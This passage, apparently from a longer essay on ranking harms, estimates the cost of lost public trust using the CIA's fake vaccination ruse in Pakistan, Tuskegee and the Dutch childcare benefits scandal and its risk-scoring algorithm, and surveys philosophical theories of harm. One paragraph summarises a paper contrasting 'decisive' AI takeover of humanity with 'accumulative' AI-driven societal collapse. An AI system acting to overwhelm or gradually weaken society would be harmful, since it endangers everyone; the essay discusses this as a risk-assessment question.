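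The argument is stronger when the government itself causes the harm, as when it imprisons people on forged evidence, than when it only fails to prevent harm, as when it does not build a safer road junction. Many people think causing harm is worse, even when failing to prevent it leads to more deaths. On that view, the country in Event B should pay for proper evidence checks before it looks for cheaper ways to save lives, because its own courts are convicting people on forged evidence.

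## The fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan: what lost trust costs in lives and money

Swiss risk analysts and British railway officials put figures on public confidence without measuring what happens when people lose it. An assessor could instead count the results, such as patients who die because they no longer trust a doctor, or deals that firms abandon because they no longer trust a judge. Event B could then be compared with Event A in deaths and dollars. Some of the best evidence comes from Pakistan, where a spying operation suddenly gave parents a reason to distrust vaccinators.

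### The ruse and its disclosure

In the summer of 2010, the CIA received intelligence that Osama bin Laden might be hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted proof before sending in troops, so it planned to compare the DNA of children in the compound with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. To get near the children, it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a vaccination campaign.

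The hepatitis B vaccine was apparently genuine, and the health workers Afridi hired didn't know what the campaign was for. They started in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011 and moved a few weeks later to the rich suburb where the compound stood. One nurse allegedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA.

American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on July 11. Islamist groups had repeatedly claimed that vaccines were a Western plot to sterilize Muslims, and the Pakistani Taliban could now point to a vaccination campaign that really had been a cover for the CIA. They accused health workers of spying and stepped up their propaganda against vaccines.

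### Comparing districts and birth dates

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured how vaccination rates changed after July 2011. They compared children by both date of birth and district, because rates might already have been rising or falling, which could make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading.

Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth. Parents of a child born in January 2011 had usually decided before news of the fake campaign broke, while parents of a child born in August decided afterwards. Parents in districts that supported Islamist parties were also more likely to hear and believe Taliban propaganda. The main Islamist coalition won 3% of the national vote in 2008, but more than 20% in some districts.

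The estimate is the change in the vaccination rate in districts with strong Islamist support minus the change in districts with weak support. For example, if the share of vaccinated children fell from 40% to 32% in the first group and rose from 45% to 47% in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once, such as the national economy. Comparing each district with its own past removes lasting differences between districts, such as how religious they are.

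In data on 18,795 young children, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that the share with a first polio dose, which averaged 42%, fell by 5.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of Islamist support (a measure of how much districts typically differ). The share with a first measles dose, which averaged 28%, fell by 5.4 points. These averages are low partly because a dose counted only if the interviewer saw it on a vaccination card. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th. The fall was larger for girls, whom the rumours had described as the main targets of sterilization.

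Polio increased too. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with 0.83 more cases per district per year, compared with an average of 0.89. This result is less certain because the data cover only four years, and the news broke halfway through one of them, 2011. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann didn't estimate how many children died.

#### Could something else explain the fall?

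The method assumes that vaccination would have followed similar trends in both kinds of district if the ruse had stayed secret. Nobody can check this directly, but the rates showed no sign of diverging among children born too early for the news to affect their vaccination.

Vaccinators might also have stopped visiting the more dangerous districts, but official records show no relative drop in polio drives in Islamist-leaning districts. Attackers killed 70 health workers in a campaign of violence that began in July 2012, but the main analysis stops with children born that month and excludes the tribal areas where the violence was worst. Some parents may have refused out of fear of the Taliban rather than distrust, but the result hardly changed when Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann allowed for the number of violent incidents involving the Taliban.

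The study can't show how far vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole, because it subtracts the change in districts with few Islamist voters. It also can't cleanly separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda. The fall was larger where people relied on religious leaders or relatives for news than where they followed the mainstream media, which covered the ruse well. The propaganda therefore probably did much of the damage, and the same scandal might have done less harm in a country where nobody was ready to exploit it.

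The damage also seems to have been partly temporary. Vaccination rates began to recover among children born after mid-2012, around the time vaccinators started carrying religious endorsements of vaccines to show doubtful parents.

### Tuskegee, economic growth and COVID-19

Three other studies deal with larger harms, but give less reason to believe that lost trust caused them.

The best of the three concerns a medical scandal in Alabama. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of poor Black men in Tuskegee, most of whom had syphilis, and denied them treatment even after penicillin became standard in the 1940s. After a journalist exposed this in 1972, Black men might have started to avoid doctors, especially men who lived nearby and identified with the victims.

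Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tested this by comparing Black men aged 45 to 74 with white men and with Black women, at different distances from Tuskegee, before and after the syphilis study there was disclosed in 1972. Each standard deviation of closeness to Tuskegee was associated with 20% to 30% fewer doctor visits by Black men. They estimated that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the 1980 gap with white men.

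The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* objected that a circle around Tuskegee covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black men may have had trouble getting care for many other reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker had partly anticipated this by showing that their findings held within the South alone and that no similar pattern appeared between Black and white women. But their data on trust in doctors come from 1998, so the data can't show that trust fell in 1972.

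In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), the economist Robert Kaestner reanalysed the data and found no credible evidence that the experiment had raised Black men's mortality. He rejected both Alsan and Wanamaker's theory and their statistical methods. Econ Journal Watch (2024), which published his critique, invited them to reply. Until the dispute is settled, the 1.4-year estimate is too uncertain to use as a typical effect of lost trust.

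University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust* reports newer evidence for a Tuskegee effect. The gap in COVID-19 vaccination between Black and white Americans narrowed over time, but more slowly near Tuskegee. This study also relies on distance from the town, so it shares some of the original study's weaknesses.

*Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), by Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc, studies the effect of trust on economic growth. Rich countries tend to be trusting, but that could be because wealth makes people trust each other. Algan and Cahuc therefore estimated how trusting each country used to be from the survey answers of Americans whose ancestors had left it at different times, assuming that parents pass trust on to their children. These Americans' answers can't simply reflect present conditions in a country where they don't live.

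Across 24 countries, incomes grew more between 1935 and 2000 where inherited trust rose more. Algan and Cahuc calculated that income per person in Africa would have been 546% higher in 2000 if Africans had inherited as much trust as Swedes. The estimated gain for rich European countries was much smaller. The African estimate is so large that the measure of inherited trust probably also reflects other things that changed at the same time. The people who emigrated in one period may also have differed from those who left in another. And the survey asked about trust in most people, so it didn't measure trust in courts.

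The COVID-19 study is the weakest on causation. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and each other. Down To Earth's *Greater trust in government, people could have reduced COVID-19 caseload, fatality rate* reports their estimate that greater trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9%. The estimate is for a world where every country has at least Denmark's level of trust, and it assumes that trust caused the difference in infection rates.

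That is a large assumption, because a government that people trust may also be more competent, and competence would reduce infections whether or not people trusted it. According to the public relations firm Edelman, trust in government accounted for only 7% of the differences in infection rates. The Malaysian health news site CodeBlue adds that trust was not strongly associated with differences in death rates. Countries also differ in how completely they record infections and deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries had more complete records.

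### What Event B might cost later

None of these studies is about courts, so an estimate for Event B has to be largely guesswork. Suppose that each year 2% of the two million adults who lost trust face violence or threats from which the police and courts could protect them. That makes 200,000 cases over five years. In some of them, the victim avoids the police because of the scandal and is more likely to be killed as a result. People who distrust the courts also lose money, for example by turning down contracts or paying for private guarantees.

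The totals below include the $50 million in direct costs and value each death at $14.2 million:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims who stay away | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| Extra risk of death for each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Extra deaths over five years | 0.2 | 20 | 500 |
| Economic loss per distrustful adult per year | $1 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Total cost of Event B | $63 million | $834 million | $17.15 billion |

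The highest estimate of how many victims stay away is similar to the drops in vaccination and doctor visits reported for Pakistan and Tuskegee. The risks of death and the economic losses are invented. Event A, at $4.84 billion, is far worse than Event B under the low and middle estimates, but Event B is more than three times as bad under the high one.

The economic loss per person affects the ranking most. From the middle column's values, raising the share of victims who stay away to 25% brings Event B to only $1.26 billion. Raising the risk of death to 1 in 100 brings it to $3.39 billion, still less than Event A. Raising the economic loss to $1,000 brings it to $10.33 billion, more than Event A.

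With the other middle assumptions unchanged, Event B ranks above Event A once the economic loss exceeds about $451 per distrustful adult per year, or $900 million a year for the country. If the country produces $800 billion a year, that loss is about 0.11% of its output. Statistical offices often revise their growth figures by more than that, so the ranking could depend on a loss too small to find in the national accounts.

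Algan and Cahuc's results would support a loss much larger than 0.11%, but only if a court scandal made people less trusting of each other in general. If it changed only what they thought of judges, $50 a year may be too high.

The estimates also assume that people keep behaving differently for all five years. In Pakistan, the effect on vaccination was already weaker among children born a year after the news. People in Event B might go back to using the police and courts after a year, even if they still told pollsters that they distrusted both. The high estimate would then fall to about $3.5 billion, less than Event A.

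### Do people avoid courts as they avoid vaccines?

A loss of trust might change people's use of courts less than their use of health services, because a parent can refuse a vaccine, but a defendant has to appear in court and a landlord needs a court to evict a tenant legally. The consequences of losing trust in courts are also harder to predict, because nobody knows how many lives a typical court hearing saves, while doctors know how well a measles vaccine protects a child.

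Refusing a safe vaccine is a mistake, but a firm that goes to a private arbitrator because the courts can't recognize forgeries may be making a sensible choice. An assessor therefore shouldn't count all of the drop in court use as a loss.

*Trust in State and Non-State Actors* (2020) offers a little evidence about courts. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues truthfully told people in rural Pakistan that the state courts had become faster, and those people then said they would be more likely to use them. Bad news might well have the opposite effect, but stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior in actual disputes.

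*Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016), by Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk, estimated that Milwaukee residents made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls in the year after a newspaper reported that police officers had beaten an unarmed Black man, Frank Jude. But Michael Zoorob showed in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020) that this result depended on an unusual final week of data. He found no significant effect without that week, though Desmond and his colleagues stood by their conclusion. If the true effect was close to zero even after a notorious beating, the 10% in the middle column may be too high.

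### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose an assessor uses the middle estimate and enters $834 million for Event B. That figure already includes the deaths of people who died because they didn't go to the police, and the losses from contracts that nobody signed. If the assessor then adds CHF 8.7 billion, Switzerland's price for a class 6 loss of confidence, the total becomes about $9.5 billion and Event B moves above Event A.

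If the Swiss price covers the consequences of lost trust, the assessor has counted them twice and should use only one of the two figures. The assessor should include the price in the total only if it covers something that the estimate leaves out.

It could stand for effects that nobody can forecast. A CIA officer planning the ruse might have foreseen that some parents would refuse vaccines, but probably not that more mothers in Islamist-leaning districts would give birth with the help of traditional birth attendants, as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found. A forecast for Event B would surely miss some effects too, and entering them as zero would understate the harm.

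That justifies some allowance, but its size needs a reason. A 20% allowance would add $167 million to the middle estimate. Adding CHF 8.7 billion means assuming that more than 90% of the harm is unforeseeable. Event A would need an allowance too, since an attack on hospitals could frighten patients in ways nobody predicts. Some unforeseen effects could also be good, such as courts starting to check evidence properly.

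The extra entry could also stand for the value of trust in itself. In that case, its size shouldn't depend on how many deaths or how much financial loss researchers find.

### If another disaster follows

A five-year estimate can also miss harm that appears only in a later crisis, as Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argue in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020). They call a society "epistemically secure" if it can reliably protect the ways people produce, share and judge information. A society without this security may seem to manage well until it has to act together quickly. In a pandemic, for example, scientists could develop a good vaccine, but too few people might believe them.

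The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh extends this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which contrasts "decisive" and "accumulative" catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a very powerful AI system overwhelms humanity fairly suddenly. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, make each other worse and gradually weaken society, until it collapses after a shock that a stronger society would have survived. On this view, rating each harm separately leaves out much of the danger.

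Events A and B might interact in this way. In the earlier example, 100 people died because they put off treatment after the attack on the hospitals. If Event B had happened the year before the attack, more people might have disbelieved the government when it said which hospitals were safe. If 20% more people had put off treatment, another 20 would have died, at a cost of $284 million. An assessor who scored the two events separately would miss those deaths.

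The cost of being less prepared for a pandemic can be estimated similarly, by multiplying the chance of a pandemic by its death toll and by the proportion by which lost trust would increase that toll. Suppose a pandemic that would kill 20,000 people in the country has a 10% chance of occurring within five years, and distrust from Event B would increase those deaths by 5%. The expected loss is 100 deaths, or $1.42 billion. Adding this to the middle estimate brings Event B to about $2.25 billion, less than half the figure for Event A. If distrust increased the deaths by 20% instead, Event B would cost about $6.5 billion and rank first.

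But Event A could leave people distrusting hospitals, which matter far more in a pandemic than courts do. The long-run argument might therefore add more to Event A than to Event B. An assessor could also use this argument to move a favourite risk up the ranking, because almost any harm can be said to weaken society.

To support the argument for Event B, researchers would first need to show that distrust spreads from one institution to others. In Pakistan it seems to have spread from a hepatitis B campaign to polio and measles vaccines and to doctors, but all of these belong to medicine. Researchers could survey the same people before and after a court scandal about their trust in courts, hospitals and emergency services.

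They would also need to show that the distrust lasts and makes a later disaster worse. COVID-19 vaccination progressed more slowly near Tuskegee, which is evidence of this kind, although other events in the intervening half century could explain it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research by Ada Gonzalez-Torres and Elena Esposito, who found that efforts to contain Ebola in West Africa led to civil conflict in places where people distrusted the government more. That supports the link between distrust and a badly handled disaster, but the distrust there didn't come from a single scandal.

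A better test would compare areas where local courts had a scandal with nearby areas during a later flood or epidemic. If people who had lost faith in their judges ignored evacuation orders more often, Event B should rank higher than it would on its five-year costs alone. Otherwise, those costs would be a fair guide to its practical harm.

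## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: wrongs that deaths and money do not measure

The Dutch tax authority spent years demanding childcare benefits back from parents who had made small mistakes in their claims, or none at all, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. The state has since paid large sums in compensation, but many people think it wronged these parents in a way that repaying every euro would not undo. If they are right, counting only the deaths and financial losses from such a scandal would leave out some of the harm. Philosophers disagree about what this further harm is and whether anyone can compare it with a death.

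### How small mistakes became large debts

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes the system. In the early years, the tax authority paid the benefit first and checked claims afterwards, sometimes five years later. If it found an error, such as a parent not paying all of her share of the childcare bill, it could cancel the whole benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and underpaid her share by €200 might therefore have to repay the full €10,000.

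If officials thought malice or gross negligence was likely, they refused to arrange a personal repayment plan. This parent would then have to pay about €417 a month for two years. The authority could seize the cars of parents who couldn't pay, or force them to sell their homes. When it suspected a childcare provider of fraud, it also stopped the benefits of parents who used that provider, sometimes without warning and before anyone had investigated them individually.

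The number of victims is still in dispute. DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) gave an early figure of at least 10,000 people labelled as fraudsters, while IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* gives 26,000 families. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that 69,000 people applied for redress and that the government recognized more than 43,000 of them as victims.

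But at least 20,000 of those were not really victims, according to an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, which NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the finance ministry didn't expressly deny this, but said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, at most about 23,000 of the recognized victims were genuine.

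Some victims also had children taken into care. Statistics Netherlands first counted 1,115 children removed between 2015 and 2020, and the count rose as the state recognized more victims. In 2022, however, it compared victims' families with similar families outside the scandal and found that the scandal had not, on average, made child protection measures more likely. Debt may still have led to some removals, but an assessor shouldn't attribute all of them to the scandal.

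Children who stayed at home could suffer too. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The mother said she had lost two homes because of debt, and the state didn't dispute this, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. Her three children had already received fixed payments of €6,000 to €8,000 each, but the court regarded these as a helping hand, not compensation for what they had suffered. It also called the family's case exceptional, so other children can't automatically rely on the ruling.

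#### What the state has paid

Every recognized parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is just over €40,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had also claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, and the state had compensated 3,300 of them. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that the most popular route for these claims was handling about 300 a month but needed to handle 675 to finish by the end of 2027. The budget for the whole operation is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

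That is more than twice the total for Event A, but it is a poor measure of the harm. If 20,000 people each received at least €30,000 by mistake, at least €600 million went to people the state hadn't harmed in this way. An assessor who used the compensation bill to measure harm would count those mistaken payments as additional harm.

#### The resignation and the polls

The government resigned in January 2021. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election, and he led the next government.

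In Statistics Netherlands' surveys, the share of adults who trusted the House of Representatives fell from just over half in 2020 to less than a third in 2022. But trust had been unusually high in 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, and a long wait for a new government and a surge in inflation followed. So the surveys can't show how much of the fall came from the scandal.

About three-quarters of the public still trusted judges, although the inquiry found that the administrative courts had for years upheld a harsher approach than the law required. So a court system can fail people badly without losing much public trust.

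### What the algorithm did and what people did

The Dutch data protection authority's report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes a risk-scoring model that the tax authority had used since 2013. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare provider, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Each month, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see why the model had picked them. A high score could delay a payment and lead to a request for documents, but a person made the decision.

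One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Being a non-citizen raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score on its own. The regulator confirmed that the model used citizenship from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority said the model had used it since 2013. The tax authority removed the indicator because it no longer helped predict errors, not because anyone had decided it was wrong.

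The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport simply as Dutch, so dual nationality was not one of its risk indicators, although IamExpat reports that it was. But the tax authority unlawfully kept records of second nationalities, and officials used nationality in separate searches for organized fraud. The regulator found both the searches and the model's citizenship indicator discriminatory.

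At 100 applications a month, the model would have picked about 3,100 during the 31 months for which the regulator confirmed the indicator. The number may be higher, because the tax authority also said staff checked nearly every application scoring above 0.8. Even so, most victims probably came to officials' attention in other ways. Some parents had been ordered to repay large sums before the model existed, and the group actions began with suspicions about childcare providers.

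The model's choices became ruinous mainly because the law did not match the repayment to the mistake. If it had, a wrongly selected parent would have faced a delay and some paperwork. In 2004, official advisers recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases, but the cabinet rejected it because exceptions would slow down a system that had to process many payments. In 2013, the finance ministry gave the benefits office €25 million for extra checks and expected it to recover the same amount every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits, so the office had a financial reason to find mistakes.

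Removing the citizenship indicator would therefore have prevented some discrimination but few of the debts. Proportionate repayments would have prevented most of the debts, though all the discrimination would have remained. An assessor who measured only money would attribute almost all the harm to officials and the law, but would attribute more of it to the model if they also counted unequal treatment.

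### Suffering, desires and objective goods

Welfarists think an outcome is good or bad only because of how well people's lives go in it, but they disagree about what makes a life go well. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit set out three kinds of answer: pleasure and the absence of suffering, getting what one wants, and having certain things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

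If suffering is what matters, the harm to the Dutch parents was their fear, shame and exhaustion. British Treasury guidance from 2021 uses a measure close to pleasure, the "WELLBY", which is one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year, and values it at about £13,000. If 23,000 parents each lost two points for five years, the loss would be 230,000 WELLBYs, or about £3 billion. Someone who dies with 40 years left to live at a satisfaction of 7 loses 280 WELLBYs, so the scandal would be about as bad as 820 such deaths.

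The same method can compare Events A and B. If each of the 200 hospital patients had 20 years left to live at a satisfaction of 7, their deaths lose 28,000 WELLBYs. Event B involves 10 million person-years of lost trust, so it would match those deaths if satisfaction fell by an average of 0.0028 points over those years. No survey could detect a change that small, and there is a further dispute about whether such losses should be added together at all.

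A theory based on suffering also gives too little weight to wrongs that stay secret. A parent who passed the check and never learned that her citizenship had raised her score suffered only a short delay. In Event B, such a theory could imply that a successful cover-up is better than an honest investigation, because the general public becomes unhappy only when it learns of the forgeries.

A desire theory avoids this, because someone can want fair treatment and fail to get it without knowing. It also fits economists' method of asking what people would pay, so the break-even price of $479 per person-year of lost trust applies here. But some desires seem to have nothing to do with a person's own life. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a serious illness, wanting him to recover and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, that hardly makes Parfit's life better. The case of a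 citizen who wants honest courts but never has contact with them may be similar, and a desire theorist has to decide whether her unmet desire counts as a harm to her.

On the third view, the parents lost things worth having in themselves, such as family life, security and a good name. Someone who puts knowledge on the list will also count what the public learns in Event B as a good. But such lists don't include weights, so a person can believe that life, family and knowledge are all good and still not know how much of one is worth a given amount of another.

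### Setbacks to interests

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), a study of what the criminal law may forbid, defines harm as a setback to a person's interests that also wrongs her. Her interests are the things she has a stake in, so something can set them back without her noticing. The most important include health, enough money to live on and some freedom from interference, because hardly any plan can succeed without them.

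Feinberg compares harms partly by asking how much else in a person's life depends on the interest that was harmed. This explains why a €10,000 debt that makes a family lose its home is much worse than the same debt for a rich family. It also suggests that each death in Event A is worse than any single loss in Event B, because a dead person can't pursue any plans. But Feinberg has no formula for how many smaller setbacks would equal a death.

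Feinberg has a useful idea about slow damage to institutions. One person who evades tax does no noticeable harm to the public, but widespread evasion would, so Feinberg thinks the law can forbid the individual act. The forgers in Event B fit this description well, but California's single-incident rule would exclude most of them.

### Dignity, domination and equal standing

Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by another of equal value. People have dignity, so nothing can replace them, and nobody may use them merely as a means.

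Under one project, the Dutch social affairs ministry wanted to drive bad childminding agencies out of business. One of its two methods was to stop the benefits of parents whose records contained errors, so that the agencies would lose their income. Lodewijk Asscher, the responsible minister, told the House of Representatives inquiry that he hadn't realized he was approving an approach that worked mostly by withholding money from parents.

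A Kantian can condemn this whatever it saved. But the patients in Event A had dignity too, as do the people convicted on forged evidence in Event B. Kant's distinction explains why neither group has a price, and so removes the usual way of ranking them. His theory is also about what people do, so it applies awkwardly to an AI system acting on its own. A Kantian would look for the wrong in how its developers or the hospitals behaved.

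In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never uses it. A slave is therefore unfree even under a kind master. On this view, the harm in the Netherlands extended beyond the parents who received repayment demands to many of the roughly 583,000 households that received the benefit, because officials could have ruined them over a small mistake with little chance that a court would intervene.

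Event B would worry Pettit for a similar reason. While the courts couldn't recognize forgeries, anyone with a grudge and the right software had some power to put an innocent person in prison. Exposing the forgeries reduces that power if the courts start checking evidence properly, so the scandal might leave people freer even as their trust falls. Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees and that governments should try to reduce the total, which makes comparisons possible in principle. Event B is probably worse on that measure, but the measure leaves out most of the harm in Event A, because being killed in a hospital is bad for reasons other than domination.

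Elizabeth Anderson argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that equality aims at a society in which nobody has to live as another's inferior. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry into fraud policy, describes how people lost that kind of standing. It found that the law had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. One person cleared by a tribunal told the inquiry they were ashamed of having been labelled a fraudster, and most of their acquaintances still didn't know about it.

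Money can pay off such a person's debts, but it doesn't show her neighbours that she was honest. Anderson's view therefore explains why an apology matters as well as a payment. It also explains why Event B most harms people who were already rarely believed, since they will find it hardest to persuade a judge that a recording is fake. Anderson doesn't say how many deaths would equal one person's loss of standing.

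### Capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. The philosopher Colleen Murphy and the engineer Paolo Gardoni brought it into risk analysis in *The Role of Society in Engineering Risk Analysis* (2006). They argue that deaths and economic losses are only some of a disaster's effects, and that analysts should estimate how it changes people's opportunities to be healthy, have shelter, move around or take part in politics.

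In their method, an analyst chooses a measurable indicator for each capability, converts it to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines the results in an index, much as the United Nations does for human development. Suppose one indicator is the share of people who survive and another is the share who can rely on the courts. Event A lowers the first by 200 in 10 million, or 0.00002. If the two million adults in Event B really can't rely on the courts, Event B lowers the second by 0.2. With equal weights, Event B scores as 10,000 times worse.

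That result is hard to accept, and it comes from giving equal weight to losing one's life and losing the protection of the courts. Event A ranks first only if losing one's life is given more than 10,000 times the weight of losing that protection.

Murphy and Gardoni also use thresholds in *The Acceptability and the Tolerability of Societal Risks* (2008). They argue that after a disaster, people's capabilities may fall below an acceptable level only if the fall is temporary and reversible, and must never fall below a lower, tolerable level. The years some Dutch parents spent in poverty would presumably breach these thresholds even if the average citizen was doing fine, as would the deaths of patients in Event A.

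### What an action expresses

The theories so far describe what people lose. On another view, an action can also be bad because of the attitude it expresses.

The idea of expressive harm became prominent in American law through *Shaw v. Reno* (1993), in which the Supreme Court let white voters in North Carolina challenge a long, thin, majority-Black voting district, although they couldn't show that it had weakened their votes. The legal scholar Richard Pildes and the political scientist Richard Niemi explained the decision in *Expressive Harms, "Bizarre Districts," and Voting Rights* (1993). They defined an expressive harm as one that comes from the ideas or attitudes a government action expresses, rather than from its material consequences. The district's shape seemed to express the view that race mattered more than anything else about a voter.

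Elizabeth Anderson and Pildes extended the idea in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000). They argue that someone suffers an expressive harm when others treat her according to principles that express an inappropriate attitude towards her. The meaning of such treatment is public, so it doesn't depend only on what officials intended or on how the person took it. Even if a Dutch official sincerely believed that the citizenship indicator was just statistics, Anderson and Pildes could reply that the state was still treating non-citizens with suspicion.

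Jean Hampton argued in *Correcting Harms Versus Righting Wrongs* (1992) that nobody can really lose their worth as a person, but that a wrongdoer can treat a victim as if she were worth less than she is. Hampton called this apparent lowering of the victim's value a "moral injury", which is additional to any pain or financial loss. On her account, repairing it requires showing publicly that the victim is not worth less, for example by punishing the wrongdoer. Even a large compensation payment could leave the moral injury unrepaired if it came without an admission of fault.

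Symbolic value is broader, because an action can stand for something without insulting anybody. Robert Nozick argued in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that people sometimes value an action for what it symbolizes as well as for what it causes. Some voters might support drug laws that don't reduce drug use because the laws stand for opposing it. He proposed that the value of an action is a weighted sum:

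*V* = *w*₁*C* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*S*

Here *C* is the value of the effects an action is expected to cause, *E* is the value of what the action is evidence for, and *S* is its symbolic utility. A country might pay to check courtroom evidence for the sake of *S*, even if the checks caught few forgeries.

Nozick gave no way to measure *S* or *w*₃, so an assessor who used his formula to rank symbolic harm could make Event B as bad as she liked by choosing a large enough number. The formula is also about which actions a person has reason to take, so even a large *S* wouldn't show that Event B was worse for the people in it.

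### Adler's reply

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, rejects the idea that what a law expresses has moral importance of its own. In *Expressive Theories of Law: A Skeptical Overview* (2000), he argues that other factors account for what matters morally in the cases that expressive theorists rely on. A racist law may humiliate people, encourage others to mistreat them, come from an official's malice, or simply deny them equal treatment. Adler thinks the law's meaning has no moral importance beyond these factors.

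The citizenship indicator is a good test because the tax authority kept it secret. Applicants didn't know about it, and the staff who checked their files couldn't see which indicators had produced the score. If expressing something means communicating it to somebody, the indicator expressed nothing until the authorities disclosed it. Yet using it seems to have been wrong all along. Adler can explain this easily, because the state was treating people unequally without good reason, which is an ordinary wrong whether or not anyone hears about it.

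Anderson and Pildes can answer that expression doesn't require an audience. A man who reads his friend's diary shows contempt for her privacy even if nobody ever finds out. But this makes their view harder to distinguish from that of Adler, who could say that the man violated her privacy and not mention contempt at all.

A better answer starts with why some unequal treatment is worse than other unequal treatment. The model also scored parents by how far they lived from their childcare provider. That could be just as unfair to an honest parent with a long journey, but few people would find it as offensive as scoring her by citizenship. Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that what matters is whether a distinction demeans people, which depends on its history and social meaning. If she is right, an assessor needs to know what an action expresses to recognize the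 ordinary wrong.

Adler could accept that meaning helps to explain which wrongs are serious and still object to giving it a separate entry in a ranking. He has the stronger argument here, because a separate entry would mostly count the same wrongs twice. But most severity scales in use have no entry for discrimination or lost standing, so an assessor who left expressive harm out of them would often omit the wrong altogether.

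### Can an expressive harm have a size?

People can easily compare some expressive harms. It is worse for a court to call someone a fraudster than for a neighbour to do so, and worse still if the court never corrects it.

Pildes and Niemi measured how compact each voting district was, partly by comparing its area with that of a circle with the same perimeter. A circle scores 1 and a long, ragged district scores close to 0, and they treated a score of 0.05 or less as a warning sign. The score measures how strongly a district's shape suggests that race determined it, not how bad that message is, so a district that scored 0.02 wouldn't be twice as insulting as one that scored 0.04.

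It is also unclear whether the harm grows with the number of people. If NRC is right about the 20,000 parents, the Dutch state wrongly accused about half as many people as its official count suggests, and their total suffering would be roughly half as great. But if the harm lies in the state's policy of treating mistakes as fraud, that policy expressed the same attitude whether it affected 43,000 people or 23,000. On Hampton's account, the harm does grow with the number of people, because each wrongly accused person suffers her own moral injury.

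An experiment on punitive damages, the money American juries award to punish a defendant, suggests how much people might agree when they judge wrongs. For *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked 899 people eligible for jury service in Texas about cases in which companies had injured someone. People largely agreed on how outrageous the conduct was when they rated it on a fixed scale, but their awards varied enormously when they chose a sum in dollars.

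So assessors could probably agree that the Dutch scandal was a more serious expressive harm than a rude official letter, and might even sort such harms into four or five levels. They could then compare Event B with other events of its kind. But to compare it with Event A, someone would have to decide which level of outrage is as bad as 200 deaths, and the experiment gives no reason to expect agreement about that.

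### A wrong to forbid or a loss to weigh

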